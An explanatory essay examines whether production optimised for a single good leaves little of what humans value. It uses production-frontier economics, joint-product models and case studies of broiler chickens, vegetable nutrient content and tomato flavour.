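# Whether Technologically Efficient Production Yields Little of What Humans Value

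## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Production uses scarce resources (land, labour, materials, energy, time), and whatever goes into one thing is not available for another. Most economies produce a great variety of goods because many people with different wants have some say over what producers make. The claim that technologically efficient production yields little of what humans value concerns an economy where this is no longer true. According to the claim, an economy that makes as much as possible of one good will make little of anything else, including minds, experiences and the other things people care about, unless someone aims to produce them.

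A wheat field illustrates the claim on a small scale. Suppose a farmer has ten hectares and wants only wheat from them. The farmer removes the hedges, which take up ground and shade the crop, along with the pond and the oak where people used to picnic. The farmer also kills the poppies, which compete with the wheat for soil and light, and clears the rough grass where skylarks nested, so the skylarks leave. The farmer need not dislike any of these things to remove them, because they take up space and resources that could grow wheat. Better machinery leads to further losses, since it lets the farmer drain the last wet corner, which the old plough had to leave alone.

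The question comes from two separate literatures. Economists came to it through joint supply, the study of goods produced by the same process. John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, put such goods among "some peculiar cases of value" and gave the example of coke and coal gas, which are produced from the same material in one operation. William Stanley Jevons replied in 1871 that these cases were the general rule. If Jevons was right, a producer who wants only one product nearly always makes others too, and some of them may be worth having.

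Writers on the long-term future came to the same question from doubts about progress. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, criticized what he called the Panglossian view that the long development from simple life to minds, language and modern prosperity gives good grounds for expecting further development to go well. He argued that this progress may have been luck, and that anyone able to look back on it would see a run of successes however rare such runs are. Even a reliable trend can end. He recommended agnosticism and did not predict a bad outcome. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, thought that a world's goodness comes mostly from explicit efforts to make it good, and found it implausible that any law of nature makes productive people happy. He was still an optimist, because he expected altruists to gain influence over time. A later reply, *Should we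 expect the future to be good*, argues for deep uncertainty because too many unknown factors interact for anyone to put a precise probability on the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, has argued that even slightly wrong values, pursued hard enough, could lose nearly everything of value.

### The production frontier

The word "efficient" can mean two different things. Production is technically efficient when no one can raise any output without lowering another output or using more inputs. Suppose that each of the farmer's ten hectares can either yield eight tonnes of wheat or serve as flower meadow, and that the farmer has enough labour and machines for all of them. A plan with six hectares of wheat, three of meadow and one idle is not technically efficient, because the idle hectare could add wheat or meadow without reducing the other. Eighty tonnes of wheat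 with no meadow, forty-eight tonnes with four hectares of meadow, and ten hectares of meadow with no wheat are all technically efficient. The production frontier is the set of all technically efficient combinations, given the available resources and techniques.

Chavas (2025), in *Production Economics and Efficiency*, expresses this as a distance. Let *T* be the set of all feasible combinations of inputs and outputs, and *y* a producer's chosen plan. The distance *D*(*y*, *T*) is the largest number of units of some reference bundle of goods that the producer could add to *y* without leaving *T*. A plan is technically efficient when this distance is zero. If the reference bundle is a tonne of wheat, the plan with the idle hectare has a distance of eight.

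A plan with a distance of zero lies on the edge of the feasible set, but it could be anywhere on that edge. A country full of concert halls and nature reserves can therefore be as technically efficient as one that makes only steel. Chavas points out that choosing between points on the edge requires information about what the goods are worth. He uses a utility function, which ranks combinations of goods by how much a representative consumer likes them, and calls a plan efficient in the full economic sense when it reaches the highest feasible utility.

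"Efficient" can also suggest single-good maximisation, which means choosing the point on the frontier with the most of one good, whatever happens to the others. With the same soil, seed and machines, a procedure that might have chosen four hectares of meadow to maximise the consumer's utility chooses none if it maximises tonnes of wheat instead.

Technology alone cannot make the claim true; production must also have a narrow goal. Chavas represents technical progress as an enlargement of the feasible set, so every combination that was possible before remains possible. If yields double to sixteen tonnes a hectare, the farmer can still grow the old eighty tonnes and have five hectares of meadow. If the meadow vanishes anyway, the cause is the choice of a point on the new frontier, or whatever pressure drives that choice.

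### The premises

Spelled out, the claim rests on four premises about an economy:

1. The goal that directs production is narrow, or foreign to human values.
2. The things people value compete with that goal for resources.
3. The optimisation is thorough.
4. No one else commands enough resources to buy the valued things.

The argument applies whether the goal is narrow or foreign to human values. A ministry that judges its factories by tonnes of steel has a narrow goal, even though people want steel. A foreign goal might have a hundred parts, none of which any human cares about. If the goal included most of what people value, with roughly the right weights, thorough optimisation would be good for them.

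Wheat and ponds are substitutes in production, because more of one means less of the other. Other goods are complements in production, meaning that one is needed to make the other or that producers make them together. An apple grower who cares only about apples may still keep bees to pollinate the trees. Even goals that look opposed can share resources. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, suggests that a party that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom could agree on a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. But it expresses doubt that such bargains would achieve much where each side's best use of resources is highly specific, which is the situation that matters most here.

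Producers can be more or less thorough. A farmer who is ignorant, busy or content with sixty tonnes leaves plenty of slack, meaning resources not yet put to the use that best serves the producer's goal. The conclusion is that the economy will make *little* of what people value, so a small amount of slack does not refute it, but a great deal would. The premise requires a producer that is able to find the best use of every resource and motivated to keep going. This is far easier to grant for an imagined economy with mature technology than for any farm or firm today.

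Other buyers can decide the outcome even when everyone else is indifferent. Econlib, an online library of economics, describes how the founders of the Hawk Mountain Sanctuary Association saved the hawks on one mountain in 1934 by outbidding people who had other uses for the land. They did not have to change anyone's mind, but they did need the money. Goodwin cautions in *Is efficiency always the goal?* that what people are willing to pay depends on what they are able to pay, so rich households' wish for luxury cars can outweigh poorer households' wish for basic health care, and the allocation that economists call efficient then favours cars. If almost all resources belonged to owners who wanted a single good, everyone else's bids would hardly count, and a market of voluntary trades would end up close to maximising that good. How close would depend on prices, since people with little money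 can still buy a fair amount of something cheap.

### Four ways for a valued thing to exist

Suppose such an economy still contains something valuable, such as a friendship or a piece of music. Someone may have aimed at it. It may be an input needed to produce the chosen good, or a joint product, an output that comes unavoidably from making another. Or it may survive in slack, meaning resources that are not used efficiently.

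People don't have to be selfless to aim at a valued thing. Christiano describes two ways the future might turn out well. In one, people whose lives have moral worth want the best for themselves and bargain their way to a world that is good to live in. In the other, altruists use their influence to make the world good. Forethought reserves "aiming at the good" for people who want whatever is in fact best and would change course if they learned that they were mistaken about it. By that definition, nobody in a world of purely self-interested people aims at the good. For the present claim, however, someone who wants her own happiness, or her friend's, is already aiming at a valued thing, and an economy that serves her wants does not have the narrow goal that the argument requires.

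Demand for an input derives from demand for what it helps produce. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall observed that people want bread for itself, but want the flour mill and the oven only because these help to make bread. Similarly, an economy organized to produce as much wheat as possible would give its farmhands sleep, company and songs if these increased wheat output. It would provide more of them until the wheat gained no longer exceeded the wheat given up to provide them, and would stop altogether once machines could do the farmhands' work with fewer resources.

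With a joint product, the producer has no such decision to make. Mutton and wool come from the same sheep, so whoever wants wool gets mutton as well. Kurz (1992), in *Adam Smith on Foreign Trade*, highlights Smith's point that when joint products come in more or less fixed proportions, there is no reason to presume that those proportions match what people want. In Smith's account, a nation could export its surplus in exchange for goods it wanted more. A person who values the by-products of an economy directed at a single goal has no comparable remedy unless they own something to trade. By-products can also be harmful, and Chavas counts pollution as a negative output of the same process that yields the goods.

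Things that survive in slack are those the producer has not yet displaced, like the poppies in the wet corner of the field. They are the most fragile, because slack shrinks as the producer improves. Needed inputs and joint products persist even under perfect optimisation, as long as no better technique does without them.

Accidental value is anything valuable that exists even though no one who directs production aims at it for its own sake. Its three sources are inputs, joint products and slack. Such value can still have a cause. Forethought argues that it would be an extraordinary coincidence for a society to hit a narrow target that nobody was aiming at, unless something explained it. Flight, for example, evolved more than once, though no agent was trying for it, because it helped animals to reproduce. Anyone who expects a single-minded economy to contain a lot of accidental value needs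 an explanation of that kind.

### What humans value

The phrase "what humans value" covers things people want for their own sake, rather than things like roads, money and machine tools, which matter for what they lead to. It includes welfare, experience, relationships, knowledge and beauty. Bostrom's list is more concrete and includes humour, love, dancing, food and drink, parenting, sport, art and scientific discovery.

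People disagree about what unites such a list and what belongs on it. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) sets out the three main philosophical accounts of wellbeing. On hedonism, how well a life goes depends on how it feels. On preference-satisfactionism, it goes well when the person gets what she wants. The objective list view adds goods such as knowledge and friendship, which count whether or not they feel good. Some people would say that things can have value apart from wellbeing, such as an untouched forest that is good for nobody. The disagreement also affects how people judge the present. An environmentalist sees the destruction of species, many religious believers see most of humanity following the wrong faith, and a socialist sees inequality and alienated work. Each may conclude that the world is losing a large part of the value it could have.

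For now the three accounts of wellbeing have similar practical implications, since health, education and money help a person according to all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that to change once a civilisation can design new kinds of beings. It could then make blissful creatures that know nothing and have no friends, or creatures that get everything they want but feel very little.

Much of this leaves the claim untouched, because a planet growing nothing but wheat would have little value to hedonists, environmentalists or religious believers. It matters more for people who value production itself or things closely tied to it. Christiano concedes that his analysis may not apply to someone who thinks that being productive in itself makes people morally valuable, and says that he knows several people who think so. Forethought mentions others who might count the growth of knowledge, complex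 systems or feats of engineering as good in themselves, and nearly any ambitious plan would involve some of those. Such people might value a wheat economy highly for its magnificent irrigation works, while a hedonist would value it only for how its farmhands felt, if it still had any.

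## When does making the most of one good leave little of the others?

A model with two goods is enough to test the premise that valued things compete with the chosen goal for resources. Let X be the target good and Y something that people value. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts produced, each as a share of the most the economy could make of that good if it made nothing else. The producer maximises *x* + *wy*, where the weight *w* is the amount of X that the producer would give up for one unit of Y. When *w* is zero, the producer maximises X alone.

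### Curved and straight frontiers

Suppose the production frontier is the quarter-circle *x*² + *y*² = 1. At any point on it, a little more Y costs *y*/*x* as much X. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of transformation. It is zero when the economy makes only X, and it rises as Y expands. The producer adds Y until the ratio reaches *w*, so the best point is

*x* = 1/√(1 + *w*²), *y* = *w*/√(1 + *w*²).

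With *w* = 0, the producer makes no Y. With *w* = 0.1, *y* is about 0.10 and *x* about 0.995, so the producer makes a tenth of the Y it could and loses only half a percent of the X. For small weights, *y* is roughly *w* and the loss of X is roughly *w*²/2. Halving the weight on Y therefore halves the amount of Y produced and cuts the loss of X to a quarter.

Now suppose the frontier is the straight line *x* + *y* = 1. Making one more unit of Y always means making one less unit of X, however much Y there already is. Substituting 1 − *y* for *x* turns the objective into 1 − (1 − *w*)*y*, which falls with each unit of Y as long as *w* is below one. So the producer makes no Y, whether *w* is 0.1 or 0.99. If *w* is exactly one, every point on the line is equally good, and if *w* is above one, the producer makes only Y.

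Zero weight on Y gives zero Y on either frontier. A positive weight *w* gives some Y only if it exceeds the marginal rate of transformation at the all-X end, which is the amount of X given up per unit of Y when Y is first produced. The quarter-circle is unusually favorable to Y because the first small amount of Y requires giving up almost no X. The frontier *x* = 1 − 0.5*y* − 0.5*y*² is curved too, but the first small amount of Y requires giving up about half that amount of X. On this frontier, a weight of 0.1 gives no Y, and a weight of 0.6 gives a *y* of 0.1.

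The wheat farmer's frontier is straight if all ten hectares are alike. Suppose the wettest hectare yields only half a tonne of wheat and the others yield eight tonnes each. A farmer willing to give up to one tonne of wheat for a hectare of meadow leaves the wet hectare alone and ploughs the rest. If drainage then raises its yield to eight tonnes, the same farmer ploughs it too. Differences between resources bend the frontier, and techniques that make resources more interchangeable straighten it. This is one way better technology can remove Y without any change of goal, even though the old combination of wheat and meadow remains possible.

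The outcome also depends on whether the producer values each additional unit of Y equally. With a constant weight *w*, the hundredth unit counts as much as the first. A producer who cares most about the first units might instead maximise *x* + 0.1 ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm. On the straight frontier, this producer chooses *y* = 0.1, while the producer with a constant weight of 0.1 chooses *y* = 0.

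### The elasticity of transformation

The elasticity of transformation measures how straight a frontier is. It is the percentage change in the ratio *y*/*x* along the frontier when the marginal rate of transformation changes by one percent. A high elasticity means a small change in relative value shifts a large amount of production from one good to the other.

The frontiers *x*ᵏ + *y*ᵏ = 1, with *k* greater than one, have a constant elasticity σ = 1/(*k* − 1). On all of them the best plan has *y*/*x* = *w* raised to the power σ. For a weight of 0.1 the results are:

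| Elasticity σ | Amount of Y | X given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (almost a right angle) | 0.79 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.0% |
| 1 (the quarter-circle) | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.07% |
| infinite (the straight line) | 0 | 0% |

With the same small concern for Y, the producer makes most of the possible Y at one end of the table and none at the other, and never gives up more than about one percent of the X. When the elasticity is near zero, there is little trade-off between the two goods.

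The shape of the trade-off also limits how much Y a producer could make by giving up a little X. Stopping at 99.5% of the possible X leaves room for a *y* of about 0.10 on the quarter-circle, but only 0.005 on the straight line. Nothing ensures that the producer would use that room for Y rather than leave machines idle.

### Gains from specialisation

The frontiers so far all bound convex sets, so any mixture of two feasible plans is also feasible. Chavas gives two common reasons why real technology may not be convex. A producer may have to pay fixed costs before making the first unit, and specialising in one good may raise productivity.

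On the inward-bending frontier √*x* + √*y* = 1, an even split yields only a quarter of the maximum amount of each good. A producer maximizing *x* + *wy* makes only X when *w* is below one and only Y when it is above. No weight leads to a mixture, since even at *w* = 1 the even split scores 0.5 and either extreme scores 1.

A fixed cost can also keep a producer from making any Y, even on a frontier that favors mixtures. On the quarter-circle with a weight of 0.1 on Y, the best mixture scores √1.01, or about 1.005, against 1 for making X alone, so Y adds a benefit worth only about 0.005 of X. If starting to make Y (fencing a reserve and hiring a warden, say) uses up more than half a percent of the possible X, the producer won't start.

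Extreme outcomes can arise even when people want both goods. In one of Chavas's examples, the consumer would be best off with a mixture, but one of the goods offers large gains from specialisation. In competitive markets, prices are uniform, so every unit of a good sells for the same amount. At the uniform prices that match the consumer's preferences, firms make the most profit by producing only the good that offers gains from specialisation, and the consumer ends up with a worse bundle. Prices that change with the quantity sold could support the mixture. Chavas finds the problem particularly worrying for environmental management. Because a badly priced market can also lead to a narrow output, such an output is weak evidence of a narrow goal.

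An economy can still produce a variety of goods when each producer specialises. Where the gains from specialisation are large, it can be efficient for one unit to make all the X and another to make all the Y. A country might have both wheat farms with no poppies and nature reserves with no wheat. Chavas also describes the opposite case, in which an integrated system is at least as productive as specialised units making the same goods. This holds if technology is convex and doubling all inputs exactly doubles all outputs.

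Both comparisons take the amounts of X and Y as given and concern only how best to organise their production. Even when they favour mixed farms, a producer who wants no Y gains nothing from being able to make it cheaply alongside X, unless Y helps to produce X.

### Inputs that carry something valuable

Suppose Y does help to produce X. Each unit of X needs 0.2 units of an input that carries Y, and the technique costs 10 per unit of X. A producer with a budget of 1,000 makes 100 units of X and uses 20 units of Y. Maximising X then also brings in as much Y as this technique can use, even if the producer doesn't care about Y.

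Then someone invents a technique that costs 9.90 per unit, one percent less, and doesn't need the input. The producer switches and makes 101 units of X and no Y. A one percent gain in X eliminates Y all at once because the two techniques are perfect substitutes, so no mix of them beats a complete switch. Real replacement is usually slower, since sites differ and old equipment takes time to wear out. Examples of this kind of input include working horses in the past and working minds today.

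At first, preventing the loss of Y would cost little. Making 100 units of X costs only 10 more with the old technique than with the new one, or 0.50 for each unit of Y. A producer with a weight above about 0.05 would keep the old technique, and so would a producer who doesn't care about Y if an outsider paid the difference. But keeping Y costs more whenever the new technique gets cheaper. If the new technique's cost falls to 7 per unit, the extra cost of the old one is 300, or 15 for each unit of Y. The producer would then need a weight above 2 to keep the old technique, which means valuing a unit of Y more than two units of X.

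### Joint products and disposal

Making one good can also produce another. Sheep raised for mutton yield wool, and the wheat farmer's crop yields straw. Marshall discussed this joint supply in the same chapter of his *Principles* where he discussed joint demand, in which goods are needed together, as brewers need hops and malt.

How much straw remains when a farmer maximizes wheat depends on how tightly the two outputs are linked. *Proper modelling of industrial production systems with unintended outputs* (Dyckhoff, 2023) distinguishes three cases. Under rigid coupling, the quantity of one output determines the quantity of the other. Under flexible coupling, the producer can change the proportions within limits. Alternative outputs only share equipment, as when a baker uses the same oven for bread and cakes, and the baker could stop making cakes altogether. Dyckhoff complains that writers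 often confuse outputs that appear at the same time with outputs that are unavoidable. The picnics under the farmer's oak took place while the wheat grew, but the farmer could have grown the wheat without them.

A producer may also be able to get rid of an unwanted output. Under free disposal, the producer can throw some of it away without using more inputs or losing any of the intended output. Under weak disposal, the producer can reduce it only in step with the intended output, so less straw means less wheat. Free disposal is a standard assumption about ordinary inputs and outputs, while weak disposal is common in models of pollution. Both apply just as well to a by-product that people love. If disposal is free, the by-product lasts only as long as nobody has a reason to remove it. If disposal is weak, a producer who cares only about the intended output leaves the by-product alone, because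 removing it would also reduce that output.

A power station that burns more coal makes more electricity and more smoke, even if nobody cleans anything up. In *On modeling pollution-generating technologies*, Murty and Russell (2010) argue that the usual models of pollution are wrong to explain why output and pollution rise together by pointing to cleanup, which draws resources away from production. They also show that a single equation linking inputs, outputs and smoke gives absurd results. It implies that a station with a fixed amount of coal could choose among many efficient levels of smoke, and that burning more coal to make the same amount of electricity would produce less smoke.

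Their remedy is to use two relations, which Murty and Russell (2016), in *Modeling Emission-Generating Technologies*, describe as an engineers' process and a process of nature. In simplified form:

intended output ≤ *f*(all inputs, clean-up)

unintended output ≥ *g*(inputs that cause it, clean-up)

A plan is feasible only if it satisfies both. The function *f* gives the maximum electricity a plan can produce, and *g* gives the minimum smoke. That minimum rises with the coal burned and falls with the effort put into cleaning. A careless operator can make more smoke than the minimum.

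When the by-product Y is valued, maximising X cannot push it below the floor. But the floor holds only for given inputs and a given amount of clean-up. Murty and Russell cite data showing that advanced scrubbers, which wash the exhaust gas of power stations, can remove more than 95% of its sulphur dioxide, and they note that enough cleaning could in theory bring emissions to zero. A producer who cares only about electricity has no reason to scrub out something harmless, because scrubbing uses resources. A welcome by-product is more likely to be lost through a change of fuel, which removes the inputs that *g* depends on.

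Another danger is that someone finds a use for the by-product. Power stations that filter sulphur dioxide from lignite smoke produce gypsum, and Dyckhoff reports that its price can be positive or negative, depending on the local market. Turning waste into a saleable product can even make it profitable to produce more waste. In an economy directed at X alone, a by-product has a positive price only if it helps to make more X, and whoever buys it will use it for that. Straw, for example, would still come off the field every year, but it would be burned in a furnace to help make X.

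### Does better technology loosen the ties?

There is a simple reason to expect that making the most of one good, X, will leave little of another, Y. New techniques add to what is feasible, and the producer needs only one that makes X more cheaply without Y. Suppose an economy knows of *N* techniques, each equally likely to be the best, and only one of them uses Y. The chance that the best technique uses Y is then 1/*N*, which shrinks as the economy learns more techniques.

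Equal chances are a strong assumption, though. Research might improve the technique that uses Y faster than the others, as when a fruit grower finds better ways to keep bees. New technology also creates new ties. Filtering smoke produced gypsum where there had been none, and Dyckhoff points out that every process for destroying waste generates new outputs. But these new by-products need not resemble the valued things that disappeared. Over the long run, ties still seem more likely to loosen than to tighten, although we can't tell from this argument when that will happen or whether any particular tie will loosen.

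According to the Le Chatelier–Samuelson principle in economics, decision-makers respond more to a change when they can vary more things. Samuelson (1960), in *An Extension of the Lechatelier Principle*, took an idea from thermodynamics that he considered vague and restated it as a theorem about maximising problems. As Milgrom and Roberts (1996) describe his version in *The LeChatelier Principle*, near a long-run equilibrium, demand for a good responds more to its own price in the long run than in the short run. Samuelson observed that constraints such as rationing dampen responses in the same way as a short horizon.

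Suppose the farmhands' wage rises. In the short run the farmer can hire fewer hands but must keep the same machines. In the long run the farmer can change both. Long-run profit is never lower than short-run profit, because the farmer can always leave the machines as they are, and the two are equal at the old wage. On a graph of profit against the wage, the long-run curve therefore touches the short-run curve at the old wage and bends upwards more sharply on either side. The slope of each curve is minus the number of hands employed, so the sharper bend means that hiring changes more in the long run.

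When the wage rises, a farmer may cut employment much more in the long run, when the number of machines can change, than in the short run, when it is fixed. Suppose farmhands and machines are measured in units such that one more of either lowers what the next of its kind adds to output by one, and that one more machine changes what the next farmhand adds by *c*. If the wage rises by one unit, the farmer cuts employment by one in the short run and by 1/(1 − *c*²) in the long run. If *c* is 0.8 or −0.8, the long-run cut is about 2.8, so the result is the same whether machines help the farmhands or replace them.

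Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022) show in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle* that the principle holds under weak assumptions about the costs of change. Roughly, a larger move from the starting point must never cost less than a smaller one. The choices must also reinforce each other, although with two inputs the result holds for substitutes as well. For example, if wages fall, employment rises in the short run and further in the long run, while the stock of machines grows if machines complement labour and shrinks if they substitute for it.

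The principle can hold even when no one plans far ahead. Dekel and colleagues prove a version for a succession of short-lived decision-makers, who adjust in the same direction as a long-lived planner would, though perhaps more slowly. An economy can therefore gradually use less of an expensive input without anyone intending the final result. The principle can fail when changes can only be made in large steps. If the ideal change is two units and the smallest possible step is three, a producer may take three at first and go back to two later.

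The theorem has limited implications for valued things. It doesn't establish whether an input that carries Y will become more expensive. If the input becomes cheaper, the same freedom to adjust makes the economy use even more of it. If it becomes more expensive, that freedom makes the economy cut its use further, but not necessarily to zero. For large price changes, the principle can fail if two inputs turn from substitutes into complements as prices change, so versions that cover such changes need further conditions. The theorem also compares choices among known techniques, whereas the one percent improvement that removed Y came from a new invention.

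Short-run evidence can understate how much employers will cut their use of an input after its price rises. They may keep using it at first because their buildings, contracts and machines are still designed around it. They will probably use less of it once they can redesign those.

### Ties that physics keeps

Some ties between outputs hold under any technology because they follow from physical laws. Dyckhoff lists the conservation of mass and energy and the law that total entropy never decreases. Mass balances hold for each chemical element separately, unless nuclear reactions occur, so all the carbon that enters a process must come out or stay in the equipment. The entropy law implies that every transformation of energy generates some unintended output. In this sense all production is joint production, and even an economy devoted entirely to growing wheat would give off waste heat.

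These conservation laws fix totals but not the form that matter takes. *A commentary on "Performance measurement and joint production of intended and unintended outputs"* (Murty and Russell, 2021) gives the example of burning coal, which yields carbon monoxide or carbon dioxide depending on the supply of oxygen. Both reactions conserve every atom, but the two gases affect the environment differently. Similarly, the carbon and nitrogen in a skylark could end up in a sack of wheat without breaking any conservation law.

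People value a skylark as a living animal, and no conservation law in physics keeps it alive. Physics does guarantee outputs such as heat and residues, but hardly anyone wants these for their own sake. A valued joint product will last only if something more specific ties it to production, such as the way a particular plant grows or a particular machine works, and another technique might not need that plant or machine.

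## What has happened when real production was narrowed to one output?

Chicken breeders have spent some eighty years finding out which of a chicken's other traits fast growth requires. At first they selected for traits that were easy to measure and reliably inherited, mainly body weight, feed consumption and the amount of meat. Plant breeders, farmers who replaced their horses and employers who paid for a single task have run similar experiments, often unintentionally.

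### Broiler chickens

The University of Alberta keeps two strains of meat chicken that have not been bred for faster growth, one since 1957 and the other since 1978. In an experiment published in 2014, its researchers raised 180 chicks of each strain and 180 of a commercial strain from 2005, all on the same modern feed.

| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Feed per gram of weight gained | Feed per gram of breast meat (days 22 to 56) |
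|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.85 g | 28.2 g |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 2.14 g | 17.0 g |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.92 g | 9.4 g |

Since all the birds had the same diet, breeding explains most of the difference. The 1957 birds spilled a lot of feed, so the last two columns somewhat overstate how much better the modern bird turns feed into flesh. Consumers gained a great deal from the change. Feed makes up about two-thirds of the cost of raising a chicken. The average American ate 9.4 kg of chicken in 1950 and 39.2 kg in 2005.

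The birds' bodies changed shape as well as size. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, the main breast muscle makes up nearly 18% of a modern bird's weight at five weeks, compared with about 9% in a strain unselected since the 1950s. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* argues that muscle growth has outpaced the heart and lungs that supply the muscle with oxygen, which makes birds prone to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. It cites a comparison of two strains in which the one that gained more weight also had more deaths from ascites. However, the Alberta dissections found no reliable difference in heart weight between 1957 and 2005 birds once the researchers adjusted for body size. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* also warns against concluding that fast growth inevitably makes the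 circulation fail.

The evidence on lameness is firmer. Knowles and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, scored the walking of 51,000 birds from 176 British flocks. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of the birds walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk. A survey can't fully separate the effects of breed from those of lighting, feed and housing. Rayner and colleagues (2020), in *Slow-growing broilers are healthier and express more behavioural indicators of positive welfare*, came closer to isolating breed by comparing breeds on a working farm. Even compared with a slower breed stocked at the same density, the fast-growing birds died more often, walked worse, had more sores on their feet and hocks, and played less.

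Breeders have kept chickens healthy enough to stay alive and reach the feeder for five or six weeks, because a dead bird yields no meat. But a chicken can produce meat without being able to walk comfortably, so health and growth go together only up to a point, after which they compete. The result can be worse than losing something good, since a lame bird may be in pain.

Healthier, slower-growing birds need more feed energy. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* models a bird that reaches its slaughter weight of 2.2 kg at 56 days, about three weeks later than today's fast breeds, and estimates that it would need 27% more feed energy. The same model suggests that breeders have little left to gain from faster growth, since pushing it to its apparent biological limit would bring slaughter forward by only 1.2 days and save 8% of the feed energy.

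Some buyers have paid the higher price for slower-growing breeds. Dutch supermarkets, under pressure from animal welfare campaigners, switched their fresh chicken to these breeds over roughly the decade to 2023. But the change didn't cover all the chicken that Dutch farmers raise for export, restaurants and processed food. European Union law limits how densely farmers may stock broilers, but not how fast the birds may grow. Fast-growing breeds remain the usual choice where shoppers don't demand sounder legs and the law doesn't require them.

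### Nutrients in vegetables

Plant breeders have also selected for weight, and some researchers suspect that vegetables became less nutritious as a result. Davis, Epp and Riordan (2004), in *Changes in USDA Food Composition Data for 43 Garden Crops*, compared the nutrient tables that the US Department of Agriculture published in 1950 and 1999. They covered 13 nutrients in 39 vegetables, three melons and strawberries, and adjusted for water content. The adjustment matters even when the difference in water is small. Mustard greens were 92.2% water in the 1950 table and 90.8% in the 1999 table, which means 18% more dry matter.

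For the crops as a group, six nutrients fell: protein, calcium, phosphorus, iron, riboflavin and vitamin C. The median declines ranged from 6% for protein to 38% for riboflavin. The other seven nutrients showed no reliable change. Results for single crops were much noisier, and more than a quarter of the differences that looked reliable were increases. Davis and his co-authors took this variation as evidence against explanations such as exhausted soil, which should have lowered nutrients more uniformly. They suggested that breeders had chosen varieties for yield, growth rate and pest resistance, leaving the plants with fewer resources to make or absorb nutrients.

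A serious weakness of their comparison is that the laboratory methods of 1950 may have read too high, in which case the tables would show a decline even if the vegetables had stayed the same. The Quadram Institute, a British food research centre, accepts that the 2004 paper found some depletion, but notes that improved sampling and analysis may account for part of it. It also quotes a 2017 review in which Marles concluded that the mineral content of vegetables, fruits and grains is not declining. But Mayer, Trenchard and Rayns, in *Historical changes in the mineral content of fruit and vegetables*, compared British food tables from 1940, 1991 and 2019 and found declines in every element except phosphorus, which was among the nutrients that fell in the American data.

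Growing old and new varieties side by side avoids most of these problems, and Davis and colleagues describe two such trials. Among 27 commercial broccoli hybrids, those with heavier heads had lower concentrations of calcium and magnesium, with correlations between −0.46 and −0.69. In the other, researchers in Kansas grew 14 wheats released between 1873 and 1995. Mineral concentrations again tended to be lower where yields were higher. In four of eight tests, newer varieties had less of the mineral measured, by 0.2 to 0.3% per year of release, or roughly 10 to 15% over fifty years. This is evidence that breeding lowered mineral concentrations, though by much less than the worst figures from the tables.

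It is less clear that this is a loss. The broccoli heads were all about the same size, and the heavier ones contained nearly the same total amount of calcium and magnesium. If a variety yields 20% more weight with the same total calcium, each kilogram has 17% less calcium, but the field produces as much calcium as before. Someone who eats a fixed weight of broccoli gets less, while someone who eats a whole head gets about the same. On this evidence, breeders diluted the minerals with more starch, fibre and water rather than replacing them.

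Breeding for higher yield cannot remove all the nutrients from a crop, because the plant's own cells need most of the nutrients that humans need. Processing after harvest has no such limit. Davis and colleagues point out that white flour, refined sugar and separated fats have lost far more of their nutrients than any vegetable has.

Breeders have also improved nutrients that, unlike iron or riboflavin, are visible to buyers. The vitamin A content of carrots more than doubled between the two American tables because breeders had selected for a deeper orange, and the body turns the orange pigment into vitamin A.

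### Flavour in tomatoes

Shoppers also can't see flavour when they buy food, but they notice when it is missing from their meal. *A chemical genetic roadmap to improved tomato flavor* (Tieman, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) measured flavour chemicals in 398 modern, heirloom and wild tomatoes and used tasting panels to find out which chemicals people liked. About 75 panellists rated more than 100 varieties for sweetness, sourness and overall liking, according to TheScienceBreaker's *Bringing the flavor back to modern tomatoes*. Modern commercial varieties had significantly less of many of the most important flavour chemicals.

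Harry Klee, one of the researchers, gave Smithsonian Magazine two explanations. One is dilution, since a plant with larger fruit can't produce enough flavour chemicals to match the fruit's size. The other is chance. Breeders rarely tested for the roughly 25 aroma compounds involved, so they lost good versions of the genes one at a time without noticing. Modern varieties contain significantly less of thirteen of those compounds.

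The losses by chance are more telling, because the plant gained almost nothing from them. *Natural Genetic Diversity in Tomato Flavor Genes* notes that most aroma compounds work at such tiny concentrations that breeders could improve flavour without reducing yield. Breeders would therefore have kept these compounds if they had given flavour even a little weight, but they gave it almost none. Growers in the late 1800s often sold directly to the people who ate their tomatoes. The Scientist's *Restoring Tomato Flavor* explains that after the Second World War their customers were distributors, who paid by the pound and wanted fruit that would keep.

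Sugar is harder to restore because it does compete with yield. *Enhancing tomato quality, high sugar content and GABA accumulation* reports that gene-edited tomatoes had more sugar and vitamin C but significantly lower yields. *Managing Trait Trade-Offs in Tomato Breeding Through Genome Editing* argues that the conflict between sweetness and size is common but not inevitable, and describes other genes that may allow breeders to avoid it.

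In the Netherlands, buyers forced tomato breeders to change. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, German newspapers mocked watery Dutch tomatoes as *Wasserbomben* (water bombs), and Dutch tomato exports to Germany collapsed. *Breeding Has Increased the Diversity of Cultivated Tomato in The Netherlands* (Schouten, Tikunov and colleagues, 2019) compares 90 greenhouse varieties released between 1950 and 2016, all grown together in 2017. Genetic diversity was lowest in the 1960s and later rose about eightfold. Part of the rise began in the 1970s, when pressure to use fewer pesticides led breeders to bring in disease resistance from wild relatives. Since the 1990s, breeders have also added many sizes and flavours. The newer varieties have a higher ratio of sugar to acid, more of the compounds with sweet and floral aromas, and fewer with smoky or medicinal ones.

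These results seem to contradict the American ones, possibly because the two groups used different starting points. Schouten and colleagues began with varieties from the 1950s, which breeders had already selected for production, whereas Tieman and colleagues compared modern tomatoes with heirlooms, some of them much older. The Americans also studied field tomatoes, while the Dutch studied greenhouse ones. Both results could be right if flavour fell a long way before 1960 and Dutch breeders have since recovered some of it. The Dutch team measured chemistry without holding tasting panels, so it remains uncertain how much flavour the breeders recovered.

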